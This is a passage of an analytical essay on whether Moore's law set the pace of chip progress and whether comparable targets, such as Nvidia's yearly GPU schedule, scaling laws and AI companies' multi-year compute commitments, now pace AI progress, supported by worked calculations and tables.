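Tuomi most directly disputes the claim that Moore's law made chips improve faster. He argues that the law never drove the industry, and that chips improved so quickly because of unusual economic conditions. People outside the industry repeatedly invented new uses for chips just as the old markets were running out. Calculators and digital clocks came first, followed by minicomputers and mainframes. The IBM PC and Microsoft's software rescued chipmakers in the mid-1980s, and the World Wide Web created another huge market in the 1990s.

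Software also kept customers buying. New programs needed more memory and faster processors, so a computer that had been good enough soon felt slow. Chipmakers invested more in new technology than they would have in an ordinary market, because customers would buy almost anything they could make. On this view, Moore's law is just the name people gave to a trend that had other causes.

Tuomi argues in part that chips never improved at the regular pace of Moore's law. His figures for Intel's processors support this. But an uneven record does not show that the target had no effect, because companies might have worked harder to meet it and still missed.

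The best reply is the evidence of planning, such as Intel's transistor budgets and the dates in the national roadmap. According to The Technium, Raj Gupta, who ran the materials company Rohm and Haas, said his industry learned from the roadmap what performance chipmakers needed and by when. Strong demand could lead such a company to invest, but the company could not work out from demand which year to be ready for. The Technium also quotes Moore on the industry's switch from three-year to two-year generations: "We changed the slope."

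Tuomi concedes that the industry was always "falling forward, hoping that Moore's Law will hold." If companies set prices and built factories in that hope, the law did influence them, and he goes too far in flatly denying it.

But the reply does not show that chips improved faster than they would have without Moore's law. Gupta and Moore described how people in the industry thought and planned. A company with eager customers and strong competitors would have needed to set dates for its suppliers anyway, and it might have chosen similar dates without Moore's forecast.

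Tuomi's account explains the regular timing of new generations less well. In 1983, Moore recalled, customers were asking Intel for three times as many chips as it had thought it could make. Within two years the boom had collapsed, and demand was about a third of what customers had predicted. If demand had set the pace, new generations should have come faster in the boom and slower in the slump, but the typical interval between them stayed at three years throughout the 1980s. Demand as large as Tuomi describes can explain how the industry paid for each new generation, but something steadier must have set the interval.

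## Nvidia's yearly chip schedule and its suppliers

Nvidia announces new generations of its chips years ahead, one for each year. This timetable is the closest thing in AI to the old chip roadmaps, though one company writes it for itself. Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, and TSMC manufactures them. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, but they also suit AI, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power.

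### Announced dates and actual ones

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and then-chief executive, announced the yearly chip schedule at a trade show in Taipei in June 2024. He gave dates for the first four generations in the table below, and added the Feynman generation in March 2025.

| Generation | Announced date | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 2024 | First large sales in the quarter ending January 2025 |
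| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | On sale in 2025 |
| Rubin | 2026, later narrowed to the second half | First sales in the quarter ending October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Rumours of a delay to its rack |
| Feynman | 2028 | – |

Blackwell was about a quarter late. In May 2024 Huang expected shipments to start by the summer, but a design flaw meant too few of the chips worked. Nvidia had to change one of the patterned plates used to print the circuit.

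Rubin arrived on time. In November 2025 Nvidia was still promising it for the second half of 2026, according to the investor site Longport. The following summer Huang rejected reports that manufacturing problems could delay it (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that Rubin systems had shipped. According to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), they brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, which was nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

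Nvidia met its promise to launch in the second half of the year, but a launch date doesn't determine how many chips customers will get, or when. In late November the bank Nomura cut its forecast for the supply of Rubin chips in 2026 from about 2.02 million to 1.63 million because memory and other parts were scarce, as Yang (2026) reports in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*. Nomura also expected some racks due at the end of 2026 to ship in early 2027.

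### A new chip every year, a new design every two

Nvidia still introduces a new main data-centre design every two years, despite its yearly schedule. Ampere came out in 2020, Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Blackwell Ultra, which came between Blackwell and Rubin, is an improved version of Blackwell.

Nvidia had also been releasing improved versions of its chips before Huang's announcement in 2024. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the fastest Nvidia data-centre chip released each year was a different one every year from 2017 to 2025. Some were minor updates, such as the 2018 chip, which was the 2017 chip with twice the memory. Huang's announcement added names and dates to an existing practice, so it is weak evidence that a new target changed the pace.

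Nvidia can also keep to a release date by delivering a smaller improvement. AI chips can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 binary digits (bits), and halving the bits usually doubles the speed but makes the numbers less precise. Nvidia gave Blackwell's peak speed as 20,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, but that included a doubling from "sparsity", a shortcut that works only when at least half of the numbers are zero. Without sparsity, the peak was about 10,000 trillion at 4 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8 bits. Blackwell Ultra raised the 4-bit peak to 14,000 trillion, but its 8-bit peak was lower than Blackwell's, at 4,500 trillion.

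Blackwell Ultra was about 40% faster than its predecessor at 4-bit calculations and no faster at 8-bit ones, though the comparison is rough because Nvidia sells each chip in several versions. It also has much less capacity for 64-bit calculations, which some scientific work needs. The American roadmap of 1992 set a feature size, a memory capacity and a cost for each date. But Nvidia can choose which measure of performance to improve, and a customer who cares about a different one may gain nothing from that year's chip.

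### What suppliers have to prepare

An AI system needs parts from many companies, and several of those companies have to start work before Nvidia finishes its design. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor, and Rubin needs a newer kind than Blackwell does. In November 2024 Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls the memory maker SK Hynix, said Huang had asked him to supply the next kind six months early.

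TSMC mounts the processor and memory together on one base, a step called advanced packaging that needs its own factories. TSMC set out to roughly double its packaging capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. The base sits on a substrate, a small layered board that connects the package to the rest of the machine. Nvidia has signed agreements with two substrate makers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, to support more production at their existing factories.

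Data-centre builders have to plan even further ahead. Nvidia sells many of its chips in racks of 72, and it designed a new rack called Kyber for Rubin Ultra. In March 2025 it said a Kyber rack would draw up to 600 kilowatts, more than four times the power of a Blackwell rack. A company that wants to use Kyber in 2027 has to choose transformers, cables and cooling pipes before the rack is in mass production. Customers also commit early. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic initially committed to up to a gigawatt of computing capacity based on Nvidia's chips.

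This is good evidence on the first of the four tests, whether decision-makers plan by the target. The national roadmap of the 1990s helped suppliers prepare for a common date but involved no orders, whereas Nvidia signs contracts. In May 2026 its inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments came to almost $145 billion, according to Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026). By November its supply commitments alone had reached $390 billion. Before then, memory already accounted for $160 billion of its commitments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

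A supplier with a firm order only has to believe that Nvidia will pay, not that its forecast is right. This differs from a self-fulfilling prophecy and from the plan for 450-millimetre wafers, where toolmakers had to risk their own money on the largest chipmakers' assurances. Such contracts can let a schedule coordinate many companies even if none of them trusts a general trend.

### Who pays for a delay

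Nvidia carries much of the risk. In the quarter ending October 2026 it kept about 75% of its revenue as gross profit, so the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion of supply commitments would last more than three years:

390 / 29 = 13.4 quarters.

Nvidia evidently expects to sell much more, and some of the contracts may run for years. If demand fell, or if a chip generation were so late that customers bought something else, Nvidia might have to pay for parts it could not use. Memory made for Rubin, for example, could not be used in Blackwell chips.

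A short delay costs Nvidia less, because customers will often take the older chip. The 390,000 Rubin chips that Nomura cut from its forecast would fill about 5,400 racks of 72, but Nomura lowered its 2026 forecast for all of Nvidia's 72-chip racks by only 2,000, to 60,000. Racks of older Blackwell chips probably make up much of the difference, although the two forecasts may count chips and racks at different stages of production. Nomura also raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 racks to 75,000.

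Data-centre builders are more exposed to delays. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8% a year for buildings and power equipment that only a new kind of rack can use. If the racks are six months late, it pays $400 million in interest while the buildings stand empty. Nvidia's contracts with its memory suppliers don't cover that loss, though Nvidia does support some of its customers. In November its commitments to suppliers and customers totalled $540 billion, of which about $150 billion was for customers.

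### How fast the chips have improved

Del Sozzo and colleagues, including Kenneth Flamm, collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted a constant growth rate to each measure. The listed speeds are theoretical peaks, which real programs may not reach.

| Measure | Doubling time, all chips | Doubling time, fastest chip each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
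| 64-bit speed | 2.05 to 3.79 years | About 2 years |
| Memory size | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth (how fast data moves to and from memory) | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Price at launch | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Power use | 15 years | 8.45 years |

The chips' 16-bit speed has doubled faster than the number of components did under either the 1975 or the popular version of Moore's law. But buyers also paid more for each chip. Across the chips with known prices, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by about 41% a year, doubling about every two years. This figure is less certain because Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find reliable launch prices for about a third of the chips.

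The fitted growth rates also average over large jumps. Before 2016, Nvidia's chips handled 16-bit numbers only through software, at 32-bit speed. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and, a year later, "tensor cores", which are circuits built for the multiplications that AI uses most. Together they made 16-bit calculations roughly ten times faster. Adding a specialised circuit can give such a gain only once, so the average growth rate since 2007 may overstate how much faster another generation will be.

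Nvidia's own account of its progress is even more flattering. Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang, holds that AI chips have improved much faster than Moore's law would predict. In 2024 Nvidia reported a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on its 2016 chip to 20,000 trillion on Blackwell. The earlier figure used 16-bit numbers and the later one used 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about 4, and sparsity for another 2, which leaves

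20,000 / (19 × 4 × 2) = 132.

That is about seven doublings in eight years, or one every 14 months, whereas Nvidia's figures imply one every 10 months. Blackwell also joins two pieces of silicon into one chip. Counting each piece separately reduces the gain to 66-fold, or one doubling every 16 months. Progress was still very fast, but chipmakers can't keep halving the number of bits for long.

### Better chips and more of them

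The growth of AI computing also depends on how many chips customers buy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold, doubling in less than five months. To add up different chips, Epoch converts each into an equivalent number of H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

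If the typical chip sold improved by 62% a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed, the number of chips must have grown by

2.5 / 1.62 = 1.54,

or 54% a year. Better chips and greater numbers would then have contributed about equally. This is only a rough split, because Del Sozzo and colleagues counted every Nvidia model once, however many it sold, while Epoch's estimate covers chips from several companies. For the largest AI supercomputers, however, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar one. Their performance also grew 2.5-fold a year, and the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*.

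The split between more chips and more powerful chips is clearer for Google's TPU chips. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* by Epoch's Josh You. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful (2 / 1.65 = 1.21), and most of the growth came from shipping more chips. A schedule for new designs could not have produced that increase without much more manufacturing capacity.

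New chip generations can also make growth uneven. The surge in 2023 came as the H100 reached customers. Epoch found some signs of a slowdown since 2024, though they were not statistically significant. It suggested that they might reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. A yearly schedule could therefore make the trend steadier without making it faster, and without anyone working harder after a delay. If speed rises 62% every year instead of 162% every second year, the average rate is the same, but each step is smaller.

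Peak speed at 8 bits can miss improvements in memory and in the links between chips, which matter a great deal when AI models run as agents. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A chip generation may be a small step by one measure and a large one by another, which makes it even harder to say what rate Nvidia's schedule is supposed to hold steady.

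### Rivals on the same calendar

A year has become the normal interval between new AI chips, at least in what companies announce. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced its own yearly schedule a day after Huang's speech in June 2024. In September 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published dates for new AI chips in 2026, 2027 and 2028. Google has recently introduced a new TPU about once a year, though it doesn't publish a schedule years ahead.

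AMD's record resembles Nvidia's. Del Sozzo and colleagues list a data-centre GPU from AMD every year from 2020 to 2025, but new designs only in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2025. In 16-bit calculations, AMD's best chip was about a fifth as fast as Nvidia's in 2017 and 12% faster in 2025. This competition gives Nvidia a reason to release chips quickly whether or not it has published a date. But Nvidia still has over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, partly because so much software depends on its programming tools. Customers therefore can't easily switch when Nvidia is late. Huawei puts less pressure on Nvidia because its production capacity was only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a forecast that this share would fall to about 2% in 2027.

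Nvidia and AMD may also release chips on similar dates because they depend on the same suppliers. TSMC manufactures chips for both, and both use high-bandwidth memory, so a new kind of memory gives them a reason to release new chips at about the same time. The DRAM makers of the 1980s may likewise have kept a common cycle because they all waited for new lithography machines.

It is hard to tell whether Nvidia is working harder to keep its schedule. Its supply commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in a single quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. Securing scarce memory protects Rubin's delivery dates, but any company that could sell everything it made would do the same. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include its research, rose 57% in the year to October 2026, but they fell from about 10% of revenue to 8%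 because revenue rose 103%. Growing sales could easily have paid for the extra effort.

Nobody has yet seen what happens when the schedule lapses. Nvidia could change it on its own, whereas the national roadmap's planners needed hundreds of people to agree. By November 2026 Huang was no longer running the company, and Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive, said that "our roadmap is on track." A new leader could still change the schedule, though existing contracts would make a sudden change expensive.

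The Kyber rack may provide an earlier test. In July 2026 rumours spread that Nvidia would postpone it from 2027 to 2028. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reported that Nvidia denied them and that suppliers in Taiwan expected no change to the chip dates in any case. Huang said a week later that the roadmap was intact, but Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that he did not address the rumour. If Kyber is late and Nvidia sells Rubin Ultra in an older kind of rack in 2027, it will have kept its yearly date by giving customers a smaller improvement.

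## AI companies' plans for ever larger computing

Nvidia can keep its yearly schedule only while customers keep buying the chips. Many of the largest orders come from AI companies and the cloud firms that rent computers to them. These companies justify the spending partly by forecasting how much a model will improve when they train it with more computing power.

### What ten times the compute buys

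A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how an AI model's error falls as training compute, data and model size grow. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A common form of the law is

L(C) = E + K × C^(−κ),

where L is the error, C is training compute, and E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Engineers fit the constants K and κ to the results of past training runs. Mathematicians call this shape a power law, because the input is raised to a fixed power.

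In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) plots curves with κ = 0.063. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the error above the floor by 13.5%, since 10^(−0.063) ≈ 0.865. In the hypothetical example below, a model starts with an error of 3.0, the floor is 2.0, and the price per operation stays constant.

| Compute | Cost of training | Error | Improvement on the row above |
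|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $100 million | 3.000 | – |
| 10× | $1 billion | 2.865 | 0.135 |
| 100× | $10 billion | 2.748 | 0.117 |
| 1,000× | $100 billion | 2.647 | 0.101 |

The last step costs an extra $90 billion, compared with $900 million for the first, but reduces the error by less. The company would need about 60,000 times the original compute to halve the error above the floor.

Companies can still justify such purchases because the result is fairly predictable. Engineers fit the curve to small, cheap training runs and use it to estimate a large run's error before anybody pays for it. But the curve does not predict which new tasks the model will be able to do, or what customers will pay for them.

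*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) made the formula well known among AI developers. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a co-author. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) corrected the earlier paper's advice on how to use the compute. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of pieces of text it learns from. The 2020 paper favoured putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Hoffmann's team found that N and D should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go to a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. Developers who had followed the earlier advice had made their models too large for their data, and the correction changed how they used their computers without giving them a reason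 to buy fewer.

### A forecast without a date

Moore's law predicts how many components a chip will have in a given year. A scaling law predicts only the result of using a given amount of compute, so whether and when a company gets that result depends on its investment plan.

Suppose compute grows exponentially at rate g. The error above the floor then shrinks in proportion to

e^(−κgt),

which is the same algebra that turned a learning curve into a steady yearly fall in cost. If compute doubles every year, the error above the floor falls by about 4.3% a year. If compute doubles every two years, it falls by 2.2% a year. If compute stops growing, this source of improvement stops too.

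Expectations can change g, because g depends on how much companies decide to spend. A shared belief in scaling could therefore hold an AI trend steady, as long as it led companies to increase spending at a steady rate. Expectations cannot change κ, just as they could not stop transistors from leaking current.

### How belief could keep spending growing

In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence, and on that basis alone, investment would soon stop paying off. But Altman also claimed that the value of each further step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The case for ever larger purchases of computing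 depends on this claim about value, which the scaling laws neither support nor contradict. Altman was raising money for such purchases when he made it.

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief describes how spending on compute could sustain itself (Friar, 2026). In her account, the spending leads to better models, which attract more customers, whose payments fund the next round of compute. She supports this with three years of figures for revenue, stated as annual rates, and for compute, measured in gigawatts. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

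| | Computing capacity | Revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

Friar takes the match as a sign that a lack of computers was holding back sales, and believes that OpenAI would have grown faster with more of them. But three yearly figures aren't enough to show this, because they would look the same if OpenAI bought as much capacity as its sales could support. Friar writes that the company commits money in stages, in response to "real demand signals", which fits this second explanation.

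Much of the spending depends on expectations, because it pays for models that nobody can buy yet. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About four-fifths of the combined amount went on future models.

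Fear of rivals adds to the pressure. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025), Amodei said in December 2025 that data centres take one or two years to build, so Anthropic already had to decide how much computing it would need in 2027. If it bought too little, it would lose customers to competitors, and if it bought too much, it could go bankrupt. He did not know whether revenue in 2026 would reach $20 billion or $50 billion. In the invented example of two chipmakers, a modest chance that the rival would hurry was enough to make a firm hurry too, but neither firm risked bankruptcy by hurrying.

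That risk has restrained Anthropic. Amodei said the company planned around an outcome near the bottom tenth of its forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In early 2026 he told an interviewer that models equal to a "country of geniuses" might be only one or two years away, but that trillions in revenue might take another one to five years. He warned that buying data centres too quickly could be "ruinous" if such estimates were even slightly wrong, Fortune (2026) reported. So even a firm believer in technical progress may spend more slowly than that belief would suggest.

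Anthropic's customers ended up wanting more computing than it had planned for. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, well above the top of the range Amodei had mentioned. The company attributed its loss that quarter to $5.0 billion of compute used under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for a donation programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The high price of last-minute computing gives every AI company a reason to commit earlier next time. But the shortage came from customers who were already paying, so it is better evidence that demand drives the spending than that a shared forecast does.

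The same cycle could also slow progress. If lenders came to doubt that larger models would be profitable, companies would build less and their models would improve more slowly, which would seem to confirm the doubts. In Merton's example, depositors similarly caused their bank to fail by withdrawing their money because they feared it would fail.

### Which commitments are binding

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Reports on the October version of the prospectus gave totals from $475 billion to $750 billion, depending on whether they counted chip leases and other agreements.

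The contracts vary in how firmly they bind the company. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the total either depends on conditions not yet met or falls under contracts that can be ended early. The other $682 billion or so, about three-quarters, is on firmer terms. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus from September, gives more detail. The figures in the table come from different versions and partly overlap, so adding them up would count some commitments twice.

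| Commitment | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloud services | $121.3 billion | Owed regardless of use, with some exceptions |
| Amazon cloud services | $110 billion | Owed regardless of use, with some exceptions |
| Microsoft cloud services | $31.4 billion | Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| Equipment leases involving Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
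| Computing from Elon Musk's xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Agreements with no fixed value | $150 billion to $175 billion | Estimates, outside the $895.4 billion total |

According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the agreements with Musk's companies had grown to as much as $120.5 billion by October. A binding contract doesn't guarantee that suppliers will build the computers. Some of Anthropic's suppliers still have to borrow the money for chips and buildings, and Anthropic warns that their capacity could arrive late or not at all.

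The timing of Anthropic's contracted payments matters more than the total. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, roughly what the company now earns in a year. Another $378 billion falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. The remaining $448 billion is spread over 15 years, or about $30 billion a year. If annual payments instead doubled each year from $69.8 billion, they would total about $1,260 billion from October 2027 to the end of 2030. The existing contracts cover less than a third of that. They set a minimum for spending, but exponential growth would require Anthropic to keep signing new ones.

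Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn points out that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Anthropic says in its prospectus that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". These commitments are the nearest thing in AI to a forecast that binds the company making it, because Anthropic has bought computers for the growth it expects and will face a bill it cannot pay if that growth doesn't come. Its managers can cut prices and hire salespeople, as Intel's did for Operation Crush, but they don't control whether customers want the product.

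OpenAI's largest figures seem less binding. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the company had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing, or about $47 billion per gigawatt, when its revenue was reportedly about $13 billion a year. At the $10 billion of yearly revenue per gigawatt in Friar's figures, the full 30 gigawatts would bring in $300 billion a year, and paying for them would take nearly five years of that revenue, before any other costs. Two months after the Fortune report, Friar wrote that OpenAI built flexibility into its contracts to avoid locking in "more of the future than the market has earned". In July, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) added that technical and commercial milestones helped decide when projects went ahead, so suppliers could not treat the whole $1.4 trillion as a firm order.

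Amodei suggested in December 2025 that some companies were taking too much risk with their spending, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). He also called infrastructure announcements "kind of frothy" in an interview with Fortune, although Anthropic has since made very large commitments of its own.

An announcement on its own may achieve nothing. In early 2024 Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief, according to Epoch AI. The figure was far larger than anything they were prepared to act on, so the plan could not become self-fulfilling. Anthropic's contracts have had more effect, but they seem to have followed its growth rather than set the pace. Its revenue had already grown about tenfold a year for three years by the end of 2025, and it signed the deals with Musk's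 companies between May and October 2026.

### Falling unit costs and rising bills

Chipmakers kept lowering the cost of a component, so their customers could buy a much better product without spending much more. But if the price of computing stays fixed, a company that follows a scaling law has to spend ten times as much at each step, as in the invented example.

Chipmakers also had to increase their research effort to keep progress going, but Bloom and colleagues estimate that it doubled only about every ten years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute rose from about $6 billion a year to $13 billion in the 12 months to mid-2025. At that rate, it doubles in less than 11 months. If OpenAI's stock of computers, worth about $15 billion in 2025, kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth about $100 trillion by 2036, close to the world's annual economic output. Growth in spending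 must slow well before then, even if everyone expects it to continue.

Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and called this "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he put at a doubling every 18 months. As an example, he said the price of text from OpenAI's models fell by a factor of about 150 between early 2023 and mid-2024. These figures cover only abilities that already exist, so they don't show how much it will cost to develop the next one. A new chip process usually gave customers a better chip and a cheaper component together, whereas an AI company can cut the price of last year's model while spending more and more to develop next year's.

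Cheaper computing can still pay for part of each step. Lu argues that in the long run it has to, and that AI therefore needs its own version of Moore's law. The argument separates the work a model requires from the resources needed to do it:

energy used = compute / efficiency.

Efficiency here covers chips, number formats, model designs and software. Under a scaling law, each equal improvement requires far more compute than the last, so energy use rises just as steeply unless efficiency rises too. Lu then adds up all the compute a company could perform with the same power supply every year. The table applies Lu's formula over ten years, again with κ = 0.063.

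| Efficiency doubles | Total compute after ten years | Fall in error above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 11 times the starting amount | 14% |
| Every 24 months | 90 times | 25% |
| Every 16 months | 347 times | 31% |

The calculation overstates the progress of a company whose efficiency never improves, because it counts ten years of operations as if they could all go into one model. A company that started each model from scratch with the same yearly budget would get no reduction in error, which strengthens Lu's case. But the power supply has not stayed the same, and companies have been spending more every year, so they have not yet had to rely on efficiency alone. Lu accepts that larger budgets can contribute, and the paper's claim that repeated doublings are "required" applies fully only once budgets stop growing.

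Efficiency is improving in many ways. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its models had helped rewrite the software that serves customers, cutting the cost of serving them by 20%, or about a third of a doubling in efficiency. But Lu finds no agreed interval for such gains, and the measured rates differ widely. One study of image recognition found that algorithms became twice as efficient every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The price of matching one older language model on a standard test fell more than 280-fold in two years, halving about every three months. These rates measure different things, and neither gives suppliers a target date.

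Lu describes Moore's law as a "coordination device" that worked because the technology made repeated doublings plausible. The only source Lu gives for this is Moore's 1965 article, which predates any such coordination. The history of chips supports the claim about plausible doublings better than the claim about coordination.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Larger projects take longer, and Epoch AI expects this to slow the growth of computing. The table gives its estimates of the lead time, the wait between planning a project and using it.

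| How a company gets more compute | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

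The wait grows from almost nothing at $30 million to about four and a half years at $300 billion, as the amount rises tenfold four times. Epoch AI rounds this to one extra year for every tenfold increase.

Its main example is OpenAI's stock of computers. If $15 billion grows 2.2-fold a year, it takes

log(1,000/15) / log(2.2) = 5.3 years

to reach a trillion dollars, which is around 2030. The increase is about 67-fold, or 1.8 tenfold steps. Adding 1.8 years once would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI gets to about 2035 because it assumes that investors wait to see the returns on each expansion before paying for the next, so the longer waits accumulate. Each 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold step, which makes every expansion take roughly four months longer than the one before. The first takes a little over a year and the fifth about two and a half, and together they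 roughly double the time needed to reach a trillion dollars.

On a logarithmic scale, this forecast line flattens, because computing would grow by 120% a year at the start but by only about a third a year as its cost approached a trillion dollars. The forecast date depends heavily on the extra wait. Epoch AI also mentions waits of eight months and four months, which by the same method would give dates of about 2034 and 2032, respectively.

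The waits can be shorter. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. When Epoch AI made its estimate, Colossus was the largest AI supercomputer it knew of and needed about 300 megawatts. By September 2026, the largest site in operation was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The biggest sites have kept growing fast, though xAI may have planned Colossus 2 before the longer waits took effect.

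Epoch AI thinks leading companies might increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their computers for training. Total compute is growing only 2.2-fold a year, so that share would have to more than double every year, which can continue only until it reaches 100%.

Belief most affects the assumption that investors wait for returns. A company that trusts the scaling laws and its own sales forecast can order the next data centre before the last one has earned anything, which removes much of the accumulated delay. Anthropic's commitments for the 2030s show that companies sign contracts well before they know the demand. Even so, its payments up to the end of 2030 come to less than half a trillion dollars, which would not pay for a trillion-dollar cluster by then. Confidence also does little to shorten the years it takes to build a chip factory.

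### Rivals without a common schedule

Nobody has written a roadmap for AI computing like the ones chipmakers shared. OpenAI plans in stages, Anthropic plans around a cautious forecast, and they have not committed to a common rate of growth. The two companies watch each other, and their suppliers know a good deal about what they intend to buy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by Forlini, that these firms could "gain insight" into its computing needs and "prioritize their own". A supplier can use that knowledge to prepare capacity in time, as toolmakers did with the chip roadmap, but also to gain an advantage over its customer.

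Antitrust law would make a formal schedule difficult. American chipmakers had a partial exemption when they planned together, and their roadmap listed technical needs but did not set production levels for any company. AI companies could probably publish a similar list of needs for power, memory and cooling. An agreement on how much computing each would buy, or when each would release its next model, would look much more like competitors agreeing to limit output. Regulators could challenge it even if the companies said it was meant to help suppliers.

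The fourth test can't be applied yet because AI companies have no common schedule that could lapse. The closest substitute would be a large company cutting its plans while its rivals still had plenty of customers. If the rivals kept building, their spending would appear to depend on demand. If they also cut back, that would suggest each company had been spending largely because it expected the others to, unless the same lenders had lost confidence in all of them.

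## Benchmarks and dated capability goals as targets for AI research

AI companies keep buying more computing power to make more capable models. For a shared target to keep that improvement steady, they would need a measure of capability to aim for, as chipmakers aimed for a number of components on each chip. The best-known candidate is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

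### How METR measures time horizons

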